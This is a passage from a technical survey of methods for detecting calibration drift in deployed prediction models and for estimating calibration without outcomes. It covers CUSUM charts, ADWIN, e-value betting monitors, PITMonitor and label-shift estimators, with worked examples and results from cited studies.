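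Measures without a significance level can do even worse. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data, drawing each day's batch from the reference data so there was no real drift. With a cut-off of 0.2, the population stability index (PSI) gave false alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50 cases, on 12 days with 150 and on fewer than 2 with 200. With ten bins and 50 cases, sampling error alone gives each input an average PSI of about 0.18, close to the cut-off. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gave false alarms on less than one day in 30. Singh reports that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results show identical counts with and without it.

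### The calibration CUSUM chart

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up evidence from one case to the next. Franck and colleagues designed one for calibration that uses the same logistic map as their likelihood-ratio test. The user chooses a specific alternative in advance instead of fitting a and b to the data. A common choice is a doubling of the event's odds (a = ln 2, b = 1).

Let p be the forecast and g the probability under the alternative. Each case contributes the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

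W = ln(g / p) if the event happens, and W = ln((1 − g) / (1 − p)) if it does not.

The running sum S starts at zero and never falls below it:

new S = max(0, old S + W).

A forecast of 0.30 has odds of 0.43. Doubling the odds gives 0.86, which is a probability of 0.46. An event therefore adds ln(0.46/0.30) = 0.43 to the sum, and a non-event subtracts 0.26. If four patients in a row have this forecast and all but the third have an event, the sum goes from 0 to 0.43, 0.86, 0.60 and then 1.03.

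W averages about −0.05 per case if the forecast of 0.30 is right, and +0.06 if the true odds are double the forecast odds. It averages zero when the event frequency is 0.38. If the error is smaller, such as a true frequency of 0.35, W is still negative on average, so a chart set to detect doubled odds has little power to detect it.

Resetting the sum to zero whenever it would turn negative keeps earlier good calibration from delaying the detection of a later problem. Without the reset, 1,000 calibrated cases with a forecast of 0.30 would bring the sum to about −54. If the odds then doubled, the sum would need about 950 more cases to get back to zero.

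The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit set by simulation. At each step, a computer draws 5,000 sets of simulated outcomes, treating the forecasts as the true probabilities, and updates a sum for each set. For a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per step, the limit is the value that 0.5% of these sums exceed. Only the sums below the limit carry over to the next step. Setting the limit this way keeps the false-alarm rate constant even when the mix of forecasts changes.

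Franck and colleagues tested the chart on forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, with one case per step and 10,000 simulated sets of outcomes. The chart in the first row of the table is designed to detect a doubling of the odds, and the chart in each other row is designed to detect the change that actually occurred.

| True state | Average cases to alarm | Median | 90% of alarms within |
|---|---|---|---|
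| Calibrated (false alarms) | 234 | 169 | 507 |
| Odds doubled | 37 | 29 | 76 |
| Odds halved | 38 | 30 | 76 |
| Slope doubled | 43 | 35 | 72 |
| Slope halved | 28 | 21 | 57 |

A false-alarm rate of 0.5% should give an average of 200 cases between false alarms. The actual average is slightly higher because the sum moves in jumps and cannot match the limit exactly.

The delay of 37 cases is short partly because the limit allows a false alarm every 234 cases, more than most users would tolerate. At a hospital with 100 patients a day, that means one every two or three days. The researchers chose this loose limit to save computing time, and a stricter one lengthens the delay. The simulated forecasts were also evenly spread, which makes detection easier than it would be for rare events. If every forecast were 0.03, roughly the death rate in the EuroSCORE data, each case would provide only about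 a quarter as much evidence that the odds had doubled.

The image experiment used a much stricter limit, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 per case. The task was again to tell vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10 pictures. In the stable version, the researchers trained the network on all ten kinds of picture, recalibrated it on 2,500 more and monitored its predictions on another 7,500. The chart raised no alarm. In the second version, they left birds and planes out of training, recalibration and the first 3,500 monitored pictures. From case 3,501, half the pictures were birds or planes. The chart raised an alarm at case 3,533, after about 16 pictures of the new kinds.

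This was a single run with an abrupt and very large change. Franck and colleagues point out that new kinds of object would probably appear only occasionally in practice, which would slow detection. The main chart, which tested for a halved slope (forecasts that are too extreme), detected the change, as did a chart for doubled odds, but the charts for halved odds and a doubled slope did not. Someone who does not know what kind of failure to expect has to run all four, which can raise the false-alarm rate to as much as four times that of one chart.

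### ADWIN

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proposed ADWIN, a monitor that adjusts its window length automatically, so users do not have to guess how fast the data will change. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values, such as outcomes or prediction errors. It divides the window at many different points and compares the average of the older part with that of the newer part each time. If the two averages differ by more than a limit at any division, ADWIN reports a change and drops old values; otherwise, the window grows.

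For values between 0 and 1, with n₀ cases in the older part, n₁ in the newer part and n in total, the basic limit is

√(½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ)),

where δ is the permitted false-alarm rate. With δ = 0.05 and two halves of 1,000 cases each, the averages must differ by 11 percentage points. An ordinary test at a base rate of 10% needs a difference of less than 3 points. The limit is wide because it makes no assumption about the distribution of the values and allows for many possible divisions. Software often uses a tighter version that takes the variance into account.

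δ applies to each check, so it doesn't limit the chance of a false alarm over months of checking. In practice, the wide limit makes false alarms rare anyway.

If ADWIN receives outcomes, it detects a change in the base rate, even when the forecasts have changed to match. If it receives outcomes minus forecasts, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, it detects a change in the average calibration error. Researchers have also used ADWIN on surgical models.

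### E-values as bets

An anytime-valid monitor limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs and however often people check it. Most such monitors use e-values, which are easiest to understand as the results of bets.

Suppose a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the odds of each event are double what the model forecasts. For a forecast of 0.30, an event multiplies the gambler's money by 0.46/0.30 = 1.54, and a non-event multiplies it by 0.54/0.70 = 0.77. If the forecast is right, the average multiplier is

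0.3 × 1.54 + 0.7 × 0.77 = 1,

so the bet is fair. An e-value is any such multiplier that cannot be negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. If each bet is fair given everything known beforehand, the gambler can multiply the results together and change strategy between bets.

By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money in such a game ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the money reaches 20 units. The average final amount cannot exceed the initial 1 unit, so at most one gambler in 20 can end up with 20 units. A monitor that raises an alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever doing so while the forecasts are calibrated. If the odds have doubled, the gambler in the example reaches 20 after about 52 cases.

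The CUSUM chart's values of 0.43 and −0.26 are the logarithms of 1.54 and 0.77. The chart represents the same gambler, except that the gambler now receives new money whenever the total falls below 1 unit. With unlimited new money, the gambler will eventually reach any fixed target even in a fair game, so the chart can limit only how often false alarms occur.

E-values are also easy to combine. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that the average of several e-values is an e-value, even if they depend on one another. A hospital could follow four gamblers, one for each of the CUSUM alternatives, and raise an alarm when their average holdings reach 20 units. A gambler with 80 units would trigger the alarm even if the other three had nothing left.

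The guarantee makes real effects harder to detect if people check only a few times. In a simulated clinical trial with 20 equally spaced checks, *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) found that betting detected a real effect 72% of the time, compared with 86% for a standard method designed for that schedule. With continuous checks, the standard method's detection rate fell to 10%, while betting's was 75%. A hospital that reviews its model every quarter may therefore do better with a conventional correction.

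### E-values for calibration

*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) develops e-values for forecasts that give a whole probability distribution, such as one for tomorrow's temperature. It uses the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability the forecast gave to values up to the outcome. If the forecasts are calibrated, the PIT is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The gambler bets that it will fall in some parts of that range more often than in others.

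For yes-or-no events, the PIT requires a random draw, which adds some noise. With a forecast of 0.30, a non-event gives a random number between 0 and 0.70, and an event gives one between 0.70 and 1. If the event happens 46% of the time, too many numbers fall above 0.70.

Arnold and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster who plans to check a new model after a year. If its forecasts are too high for six months and too low for the next six, the PITs for the whole year may look uniform, so a single test at the end may find nothing wrong. A gambler who learns from recent cases can grow rich during the first half-year, and the forecaster is allowed to raise the alarm then, even without having planned to.

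### PITMonitor

Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, adapts this approach to detect a change in calibration. PITMonitor doesn't require the PITs to be uniform, only that their distribution stay the same. Each new case goes through four steps:

1. The monitor calculates the PIT and ranks it among all the PITs so far.
2. It converts the rank to a number between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so this number is uniform even for a badly calibrated model.
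3. It bets on where the number will fall, using a histogram of the earlier numbers with 100 bins. If a bin holds 2% of the counts, which include one artificial count per bin at the start, a number in that bin pays 100 × 0.02 = 2. A bin with 0.5% pays 0.5.
4. It updates the total money M and raises an alarm if M reaches 20.

The monitor cannot know in advance when a change will happen, and a gambler who starts too early may lose nearly everything before it does. PITMonitor therefore divides the initial unit among gamblers who start at every possible case t, each with a share of 1/(t(t + 1)). These shares add up to 1. Because all the active gamblers make the same bet, one simple formula covers them all:

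new M = e × (old M + 1/(t(t + 1))),

where e is the payoff of the current bet and M is zero before the first case.

By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, but later gamblers' smaller shares make later changes harder to detect. The gambler who starts at case 1,000 has about a millionth of a unit and must multiply it by 20 million to trigger the alarm without the other gamblers' money. On a logarithmic scale, this takes 5.6 times as much evidence as multiplying it by 20.

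Farran compared PITMonitor with the seven drift detectors in River, a software library for streaming data. A neural network predicted a normal distribution for a numerical outcome in an artificial dataset. Each of 10,000 test streams had 2,500 cases before the change and 2,500 after it. In the abrupt scenario, all the inputs' effects changed at once. In the gradual one, a 500-case transition mixed old and new cases. In the local one, the change affected only part of the input space and expanded in three stages. The table gives the share of streams with a false alarm before the change and, for each scenario, the share with a correct detection and the average delay, measured in cases.

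| Detector | False alarms | Abrupt | Gradual | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2%, 77 | 96.2%, 189 | 96.2%, 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0%, 60 | 94.0%, 168 | 52.5%, 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8%, 405 | 90.0%, 666 | 22.0%, 2,050 |
| HDDM_W | 90.5% | 9.4%, 15 | 9.4%, 46 | 9.4%, 586 |
| EDDM | 91.3% | 8.7%, 344 | 8.7%, 562 | 1.6%, 1,759 |
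| KSWIN | 97.1% | 2.9%, 16 | 2.8%, 172 | 2.8%, 656 |
| Page-Hinkley | 99.6% | 0.4%, 1 | 0.4%, 6 | 0.4%, 70 |

ADWIN did better than PITMonitor on every measure here. Each method's false-alarm and detection rates add up to 100%, because a stream with an early false alarm could not count as a detection and both methods detected the change in all the other streams. Their sensitivity can therefore be compared only by their delays, not by their detection rates. In the local scenario, PITMonitor's average delay of 1,919 cases means the alarm usually came after the third stage had begun.

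ADWIN's delay was 27 cases in two different scenarios, probably because by default it checks for a change only at every 32nd case. The first check after case 2,500 is at case 2,528, and both changes were apparently large enough for ADWIN to detect them then.

PITMonitor's advantage is a guarantee that covers an unlimited future, which a simulation with 2,500 stable cases cannot test. The set-up also partly explains the poor results of some other detectors. Farran ran them all with default settings. Four of them need a series of right and wrong answers, which the experiment created by counting a prediction as wrong if its error exceeded the median error on the training data. Tuning these detectors could probably prevent many of the false alarms.

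### Tracking losses and conformal scores

Because some shifts are harmless, Podkopaev and Ramdas raise an alarm only if the model's average loss exceeds its loss on a reference sample by more than a tolerance. The loss can be the share of wrong answers, the Brier score or any other bounded measure. They calculate an upper confidence bound for the reference loss and a lower one for the average loss since monitoring began, and the alarm requires

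lower bound now > upper bound for the reference + tolerance.

The lower bound for current data holds simultaneously at all times, and the permitted error probability is split between it and the upper bound for reference data. In one simulation with 1,000 reference cases, the upper bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the estimated error rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the lower bound had to be about 7.5 points above that estimate for an alarm.

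On handwritten digits, the method did not raise an alarm for some visible distortions that hardly affected accuracy. Shifting the digits within the picture looked harmless but consistently set off the alarm, because the network then made many more mistakes. On images of everyday objects, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently set off the alarm.

An average over all cases since monitoring began responds slowly to late changes. If the error rate rises by 10 points after 10,000 cases, the average takes another 10,000 cases to rise by 5 points. One solution is to start a new test at every case and act on the first alarm from any of them, but this controls only the average time between false alarms. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) keeps the comparison with a nominal loss and adapts it to settings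 with few labels.

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) also try to avoid unnecessary alarms. Their monitor scores how unusual each case's outcome is given the model's prediction, ranks that score among those of reference cases and bets on the rank. If the mix of inputs changes, the monitor reweights the reference cases as in the correction for covariate shift. It raises an alarm if the reweighted ranks still aren't uniformly distributed. A second betting test uses only the inputs. If both tests detect a change, the diagnosis is a covariate shift too extreme to correct. If only the first does, the diagnosis is a concept shift.

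On medical expense data, a mild covariate shift made the model's prediction intervals cover slightly more outcomes than intended. The unweighted monitor raised an alarm anyway, and the weighted one did not. The weighted monitor detected harmful concept shifts after an average of 116 to 190 cases on three datasets, compared with 537 to 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the two methods test different hypotheses. Prinster and colleagues' method tests for any change in the strangeness scores, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's tests for a rise in the average loss. Most of the gap also disappears when both methods limit only the average time between false alarms. The delays are then 102 and 111 cases on one dataset, 156 and 154 on another, and 143 and 193 on the third.

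The main theorem in *WATCH* needs the assumption that each new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. Early versions omitted this assumption, but Prinster and colleagues have since added it, and the correction does not affect the experiments.

### Calibration itself, or change since a baseline

The CUSUM chart and Arnold and colleagues' e-values test calibration directly, by comparing outcomes with forecasts. The other monitors compare current data with earlier data.

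| Monitor | Baseline | Does the baseline absorb new cases? | What the false-alarm limit covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration CUSUM | The forecasts | No | Each step |
| Arnold and colleagues | The forecasts | No | All future checks |
| ADWIN | Older part of its window | Yes | Each check |
| PITMonitor | All earlier cases | Yes | All future checks |
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Loss on a fixed sample | No | All future checks |
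| Prinster and colleagues | Reference cases | Until the inputs change | All future checks, or average time between false alarms |

Using the CUSUM chart on a model that was miscalibrated from the start, such as EuroSCORE, requires first recalibrating the model on the reference dataset. The chart's limits are then calculated as if the recalibrated forecasts were exact, so any remaining error will eventually cause alarms.

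PITMonitor does not respond to a constant error, but it also responds when calibration improves. A change in the mix of forecasts alone can trigger it too, but only if the model is miscalibrated, because the distribution of the PITs then depends on that mix.

Tracking the Brier score can miss a loss of calibration. The invented hospital's Brier score improved in the year its forecasts became too high, so Podkopaev and Ramdas's method would raise no alarm if it tracked that score. The method could detect the problem by tracking a different loss, such as (1 + forecast − outcome)/2, whose average rises from 0.50 to 0.54.

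### How a moving baseline absorbs slow drift

A monitor that updates its baseline as it runs gradually absorbs new conditions into that baseline, as a reference dataset that moves forward in time does. PITMonitor ranks each new case against the cases before it. If a change happens at case 2,500, half of those earlier cases come from after the change by case 5,000, and new cases no longer look so unusual. Farran notes that detection has to happen before the signal fades. A change after a long stable period is the hardest to detect, because the histogram adapts slowly and the later gamblers have little money.

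ADWIN can detect slow drift, but late. If an event rate rises steadily by 1 percentage point every 1,000 cases, the averages of the two halves of the window differ by half the total rise. With the basic limit and δ = 0.05, ADWIN detects the change after about 10,300 cases, when the rate has risen by about 10 points. It then drops old cases and starts again from a higher baseline.

Some versions of the Page-Hinkley test, closely related to CUSUM, have the same weakness. Franck and colleagues explain that in quality control the baseline is a target or an estimate from earlier data. Drift-detection software usually sets the baseline to the average of all cases so far, including the current one.

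*The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) calculates the exact loss for a simple monitor that adjusts its own alarm threshold. The monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds the threshold. To keep the long-run alarm rate at α, it increases the threshold by η(1 − α) after an alarm and lowers it by ηα after every other case, where η sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, if the score suddenly rises by 1 unit and stays there, the monitor produces 10 extra alarms in total and then returns to its usual 5%. If the score instead rises by 0.001 per case, the alarm rate settles at 6%, however far the score has drifted.

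The extra percentage point is easier to detect than the usual binomial formula suggests, because the adjustment also makes the alarm rate vary much less than it would by chance. For normally distributed scores, Atarmla's formulas imply that the excess reaches two standard deviations after about 430 cases, compared with 1,900 under the binomial formula. If the drift is ten times slower, the numbers are about 4,300 and 190,000.

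No monitor can avoid the problem entirely if it must ignore harmless drift of the same shape as the fault. If it must tolerate any drift up to a certain speed, a fault that changes the data no faster than that produces the same data as harmless drift. The chance of an alarm then cannot exceed the permitted false-alarm rate. This also holds for e-values. Atarmla extends the result to faults of up to twice the tolerated speed, which remain hidden only if harmless drift in the opposite direction partly cancels them.

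A fixed baseline avoids this, and it suits calibration because a hospital has no reason to tolerate forecasts that get steadily worse. If the true frequency of the outcome among patients with a forecast of 0.30 rises slowly, the CUSUM chart for doubled odds starts to climb once that frequency passes 0.38, however many years the rise takes.

### What the simulations leave out

In these experiments, each outcome is known before the next forecast. If a hospital instead forecasts death within 30 days for 100 patients a day, about 3,000 patients receive forecasts after a change before the outcomes of the first day's patients are all known. A detection delay of 37 cases then adds less than half a day to the month of waiting. Deaths are also known as soon as they happen, while survival is certain only after 30 days, so a monitor that processes outcomes as they arrive initially processes too high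 a proportion of deaths.

Delays can also invalidate the guarantee. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) points out that simply multiplying the e-values is not anytime-valid for forecasts more than one step ahead. If a forecaster predicts inflation a year ahead every month, one price shock can make many overlapping forecasts wrong in the same direction, so the gambler wins several bets from a single surprise. One repair changes the rule for when to stop and raise the alarm, and the other multiplies each e-value by a correction that depends on the worst possible results of later bets.

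Dependence between cases causes similar trouble without any delay. Suppose patients come in groups of five who always have the same outcome, as in an extreme outbreak, and each has a forecast of 0.30 that is right on average. Betting on doubled odds multiplies the gambler's money by 1.54⁵ ≈ 8.6 if the group has the event and by 0.77⁵ ≈ 0.27 if it does not. The average multiplier per group is

0.3 × 8.6 + 0.7 × 0.27 ≈ 2.8

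instead of 1, so the money can grow without any loss of average calibration. An ordinary 5% test on many such groups would give a false alarm about 38% of the time. The simulations by Franck and colleagues and by Farran draw stable cases independently, so their false-alarm rates do not cover this situation. Seasonal patterns are a further risk for PITMonitor, whose guarantee assumes that the PITs keep the same distribution all year.

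Most experiments also introduce one change at a time. Farran's local scenario has three stages, and PITMonitor's estimate of when the change began was off by 1,839 cases on average because it tends to find the strongest stage instead of the first. The diagnosis in *WATCH* also becomes unreliable with several changes. If the inputs and the risks both change, both gamblers may detect a change, and the monitor would report an extreme covariate shift. Label shift could produce the same report because it changes both the inputs and the risks.

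## Estimating calibration when outcomes are late or missing

A bank that forecasts default within a year always lacks outcomes for about the last year of its forecasts. A hospital that uses a model to read scans may never learn most of the true diagnoses, because each one takes a specialist's time. Both can still estimate calibration from current inputs and forecasts, but only by assuming what kind of shift has occurred. The hospital can also pay a specialist to check a sample.

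### The base rate from the confusion matrix

Under label shift, the odds correction gives the right forecasts once the new base rate is known, so only that rate has to be estimated. The oldest method uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model flags cases with and without the event.

Suppose the base rate in the reference dataset was 10%. The model flagged 80% of the patients who had the event and 10% of those who did not, which makes 17% of all patients. It now flags 24%. Label shift leaves the 80% and the 10% unchanged, so the new base rate r′ has to satisfy

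0.80 r′ + 0.10 (1 − r′) = 0.24,

which gives r′ = (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20. The base rate has doubled, although the share of flagged patients rose by less than half.

This method works even with badly calibrated forecasts because it uses observed rates. Its main weakness is that the division magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 current patients, the flagged share has a standard error of 1.35 percentage points, and dividing by 0.70 raises this to 1.9 points for the base rate. If the model flagged 55% of events and 45% of non-events, the divisor would be 0.10 and the base rate's standard error would be about 16 points. A common variant uses the forecasts themselves instead of the flags and solves for the base rate that reproduces the current average forecast.

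### The base rate by expectation-maximisation

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed a second method in 2002, based on the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, describe its two steps, which alternate until the estimate stops changing:

1. Apply the odds correction to every current forecast, using the latest estimate of the new base rate.
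2. Take the average of the corrected forecasts as the next estimate.

In the theory section's ambiguity example, the reference base rate was 18%, and 30% of current patients have a forecast of 0.50 while the rest have 0.10, so the average forecast is 22%. Correcting the forecasts for a base rate of 22% raises their average to 26%. Repeating the correction with each new average gives 29%, 31% and eventually 41%. The initial 22% is the base rate found earlier for covariate shift, and the final 41% is the one found for label shift.

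EM is reliable only if the forecasts were calibrated on the reference data. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) finds that, for a classifier with two possible outputs, EM's error is proportional to both the miscalibration and the size of the shift. For example, suppose the reference base rate is 50% and a model classifies 80% of events and 80% of non-events correctly, but gives forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 where 0.8 and 0.2 would be right. If the base rate rises to 70%, EM estimates 65%, and if it rises to 90%, EM estimates 80%. Estimating the base rate from the confusion matrix gives the right answer in both cases.

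The usual remedy is to recalibrate on the reference data first, with a map that includes a constant as well as a temperature. Zhang and colleagues report that EM consistently beat the confusion matrix in earlier comparisons after this recalibration. Their method starts from the most confident predictions and updates the base rate one case at a time. It uses only the more likely outcome for each case, so it tolerates worse calibration, and it beat EM on two image datasets. Jeong, An and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Online Adaptation under Label Shift*, instead use a separate calibrated classifier only to estimate the base rate in a stream of unlabelled data.

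### Calibration error without outcomes

Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, go from the base rate to the calibration error itself. With two outcomes and forecasts in bins, their estimate for each bin is

event frequency = (r′/r) × (share of all reference cases that are in the bin and had the event) / (share of current cases in the bin).

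In the ambiguity example, r′/r is 0.41/0.18 = 2.28. In the reference dataset, 10% of patients had a forecast of 0.50 and the event. Among current patients, 30% have a forecast of 0.50, so the estimated event frequency at that forecast is 2.28 × 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.76. At a forecast of 0.10, it is 2.28 × 0.08 / 0.70 = 0.26. The estimated ECE, which uses no current outcomes, is 0.3 × 0.26 + 0.7 × 0.16 = 0.19. If the shift is actually a covariate shift, the true ECE is zero.

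Popordanoska and colleagues tested the estimate on product reviews and wildlife camera photographs, for which they had the true labels for comparison. The table gives calibration errors multiplied by 100.

| Data and model | Reference | Current, true | Current, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, BERT | 0.29 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| Reviews, RoBERTa | 0.92 | 2.27 | 2.02 |
| Reviews, DistilBERT | 2.37 | 4.37 | 4.41 |
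| Wildlife, ResNet-50 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.13 |
| Wildlife, ViT-Large | 0.75 | 1.08 | 1.38 |
| Wildlife, Swin-Large | 0.73 | 1.07 | 1.17 |

The estimates showed an increase in every test, but they were too high for all the wildlife models. For ViT-Large, the estimated increase was almost twice the true one. The researchers created the shift by removing cases until every class was equally common, so the label-shift assumption was true by design, and these tests don't show how the estimate performs when it fails. On tumour images, the estimates were furthest from the true values with the smallest samples (1,000 reference and 1,000 current cases).

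A later method from the same group, *LaSCal*, uses an estimate of this kind to recalibrate the model. It chooses the temperature with the lowest estimated error. No temperature changes a forecast of 0.50, so in the ambiguity example the best temperature corrects only the forecast of 0.10 and leaves an ECE of 0.08. The odds correction would remove all of the error in this example.

### Weights for covariate shift

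Correcting for covariate shift requires the weights w(x), but with many inputs nobody can count how often each combination occurs. Moreo describes a way around this that some calibration methods use: train a second classifier to tell current cases from reference cases. If it gives a case the probability d of being current, the weight is

w = d / (1 − d) × (number of reference cases / number of current cases).

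In the theory section's two-group example, 1,000 reference and 1,000 current patients all have a forecast of 0.30. The riskier group has 500 of the reference patients and 900 of the current ones, so a good second classifier gives a patient from this group a 900/1,400 = 64% chance of being current. The patient's weight is then 0.64/0.36 = 1.8, and the reweighted event frequency is 0.38, both the same as before.

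The hospital can now estimate how well the model performs on these patients. The forecast of 0.30 is 8 percentage points too low, and its expected Brier score is 0.38 × 0.7² + 0.62 × 0.3² = 0.24. The hospital can repeat this for every forecast to estimate a calibration curve, and use the corrected forecasts to calculate expected values for accuracy and other measures.

If the second classifier separates current from reference cases almost perfectly, as one did for Afrin and Shihab's judges, the weights are useless.

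### Why the model's own confidence is not enough

If the hospital had skipped the weights and taken the forecast of 0.30 as the true risk, it would have estimated a calibration error of zero. The same would happen with any model and any shift. When missing outcomes are filled in from the forecasts, the estimated number of events equals the sum of the forecasts, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 1. In the invented hospital's later year, this method would give an estimate of 180 events when only 100 happened.

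The same problem affects estimates of accuracy. A popular method estimates a classifier's accuracy as its average confidence on unlabelled data. This method would have missed the loss of accuracy in Xie and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama model, because the model's average confidence hardly fell.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem in radar, where changing background echoes make detectors overconfident and nobody can quickly verify whether a target was real. The paper shows that average confidence tends to overestimate performance under shift, and that the size of the error is closely related to the gap between the predicted and true shares of each label. Its alternative method measures how much probability would have to move between "target" and "background" for the detector's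 outputs to match the mix of labels in the training data. On measured radar data, this method was consistently more accurate than the other label-free methods tested.

But it uses the training data's mix of labels as its standard, so a real change in the base rate looks like a loss of performance. If targets rose from 10% to 30% of cases, a detector that was always right would get an estimated error rate of 20%.

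Garg and colleagues use a confidence threshold instead of averaging the confidence values. They set the threshold so that the share of reference cases below it equals the model's error rate on those cases, then use the share of current cases below it to estimate the current error rate. If the model was wrong on 10% of reference cases and 18% of current cases fall below the threshold, the estimated error rate is 18%. This works even when confidence is badly scaled, but it assumes that confidence relates to errors as it did in the reference data.

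A single correction can also be wrong for individual classes. Suppose a model predicts "no tumour" for 900 scans with a confidence of 0.95 and is right on 90% of them, and predicts "tumour" for 100 scans with a confidence of 0.60 and is right on 80%. Its average confidence is 91.5% and its accuracy 89%. A correction that lowers all confidence values until their average matches the accuracy makes the tumour predictions even more underconfident.

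*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) therefore fits a separate correction for each class on labelled reference data and combines several measures of confidence. Over six tasks and 6,572 test settings, this reduced the error of the performance estimates by 43% for real-world classification and by more than half for segmentation, where a model marks regions of an image. The method can also estimate sensitivity and precision, which matter more than accuracy when most scans are healthy. However, because the corrections come from the reference data, they cannot show whether the risks themselves have changed.

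### Comparing the methods under both shifts

In May 2025, Moreo compared methods for three tasks when current outcomes are unavailable: calibrating forecasts, estimating the base rate and predicting accuracy. Moreo proved that a perfect method for any of these tasks would also solve the other two. For example, the average of perfectly calibrated forecasts is the base rate, and someone who could estimate the base rate of any group could calibrate a model by estimating the base rate among the cases that received each forecast. Moreo used these relationships to adapt methods for one task to another.

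For covariate shift, the experiments used reviews from IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp. Three language models learned to recognise positive reviews from one site, and each test sample of 250 reviews contained a larger share from another site. For label shift, the experiments used ten tabular datasets and four kinds of classifier, with test samples of 250 cases and base rates anywhere from 0% to 100%.

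| Task | Best under covariate shift | Best under label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrating forecasts | DoC, PCC | EM, DMCal |
| Estimating the base rate | TransCal | KDEy, then the confusion matrix and EM |
| Predicting accuracy | DoC, Garg and colleagues' threshold, PCC | LEAP, DoC |

- DoC learns from labelled samples how a fall in average confidence translates into a fall in accuracy.
- PCC averages the forecasts and assumes they are still right.
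- TransCal recalibrates the model with weights for covariate shift.
- KDEy and DMCal look for the mixture of past events and non-events that best matches the current forecasts.
- LEAP predicts accuracy by solving equations that hold under label shift, with a base rate from KDEy.

Under label shift, the choice of method made a large difference. In one dataset, only 2% of the training cases were events. With logistic regression, the typical gap between forecast and frequency was about 37 percentage points after Platt scaling fitted on the reference data, compared with 23 for *LaSCal* and 10 for EM.

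The results also showed that EM needs calibrated forecasts. With forecasts from naive Bayes, a simple classifier known for poor calibration, EM's base-rate estimates were off by an average of 5.9 points on one dataset, and recalibrating the forecasts first lowered this error to 1.9 points. On another dataset, the error was 12.8 points with or without recalibration, compared with 4.4 for the confusion-matrix method.

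Making the wrong assumption about the shift could be much worse than making no correction. When a model trained on Yelp reviews was applied to Rotten Tomatoes, making no correction, which assumes that accuracy has not changed, gave an average error of 11 points. An estimate based on EM was off by 46 points, and one based on the confusion matrix by 25. For base rates, the ranking of the methods almost reversed between covariate shift and label shift, with TransCal going from first to last.

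The covariate-shift results need some caution because all three review datasets were half positive and half negative. The base rate therefore stayed at 50% apart from sampling error, and a constant estimate of 50% would have been off by only about 2.5 points. This favours methods whose estimates hardly change. TransCal may be one of them, since under label shift it was typically off by about 20 points, not far from the 25 points for a constant estimate of 50%.

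DoC did well under both shifts. For the label-shift tests, however, it learned from samples with deliberately varied base rates, which provided information in advance about the kind of shift, as Moreo acknowledges. Under strong covariate shift, no method predicted accuracy reliably.

### A few true outcomes and many predicted ones

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* assumes that some true outcomes are available. A second model, or even the monitored model itself, predicts the missing ones. The monitor then estimates the average loss as

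average predicted loss on unlabelled cases + average of (true loss − predicted loss) on labelled cases.

The second term corrects for the second model's errors. Suppose the loss is the share of wrong answers. On 1,500 unlabelled cases, the second model classifies 12% of the answers as wrong. On 100 labelled cases, it classifies 13% as wrong, but 20% actually are. The estimated loss is 12 + (20 − 13) = 19%.

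This estimate is correct on average, however bad the second model is, as long as the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population. A good second model makes it more precise. If 12 of the 13 answers it classified as wrong were wrong, the standard error is 3.0 points, compared with 4.0 for the 100 labelled cases alone. The predictions then improve precision about as much as 74 extra labels would. The monitor can also multiply the predicted losses by a factor that it estimates from earlier data. This factor falls towards zero if the predictions are uninformative.

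The alarm rule is Podkopaev and Ramdas's, with an anytime-valid lower bound on the current loss. The tests supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step and allowed a generous 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

| Test | Loss passes the limit | Alarm with predictions | Alarm with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with increasing noise | Step 600 | Step 760 | Step 800 |
| Language model, harder questions from step 200 | Step 280 | Step 500 | Step 530 |

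A monitor that used no labels raised no alarm in the image test. Such monitors must assume how well a proxy for the loss separates good predictions from bad ones, and this assumption is hard to check without labels.

The predictions shortened the delay by 20% in the first test and 12% in the second. Stronger second models helped more. With GPT-4.1, the alarm for the language model came at about step 450. The gain is limited partly because adding and subtracting predicted losses widens the range of possible values, which the anytime-valid bound has to allow for. If the second model is weak, the wider range can add more delay than the predictions remove.

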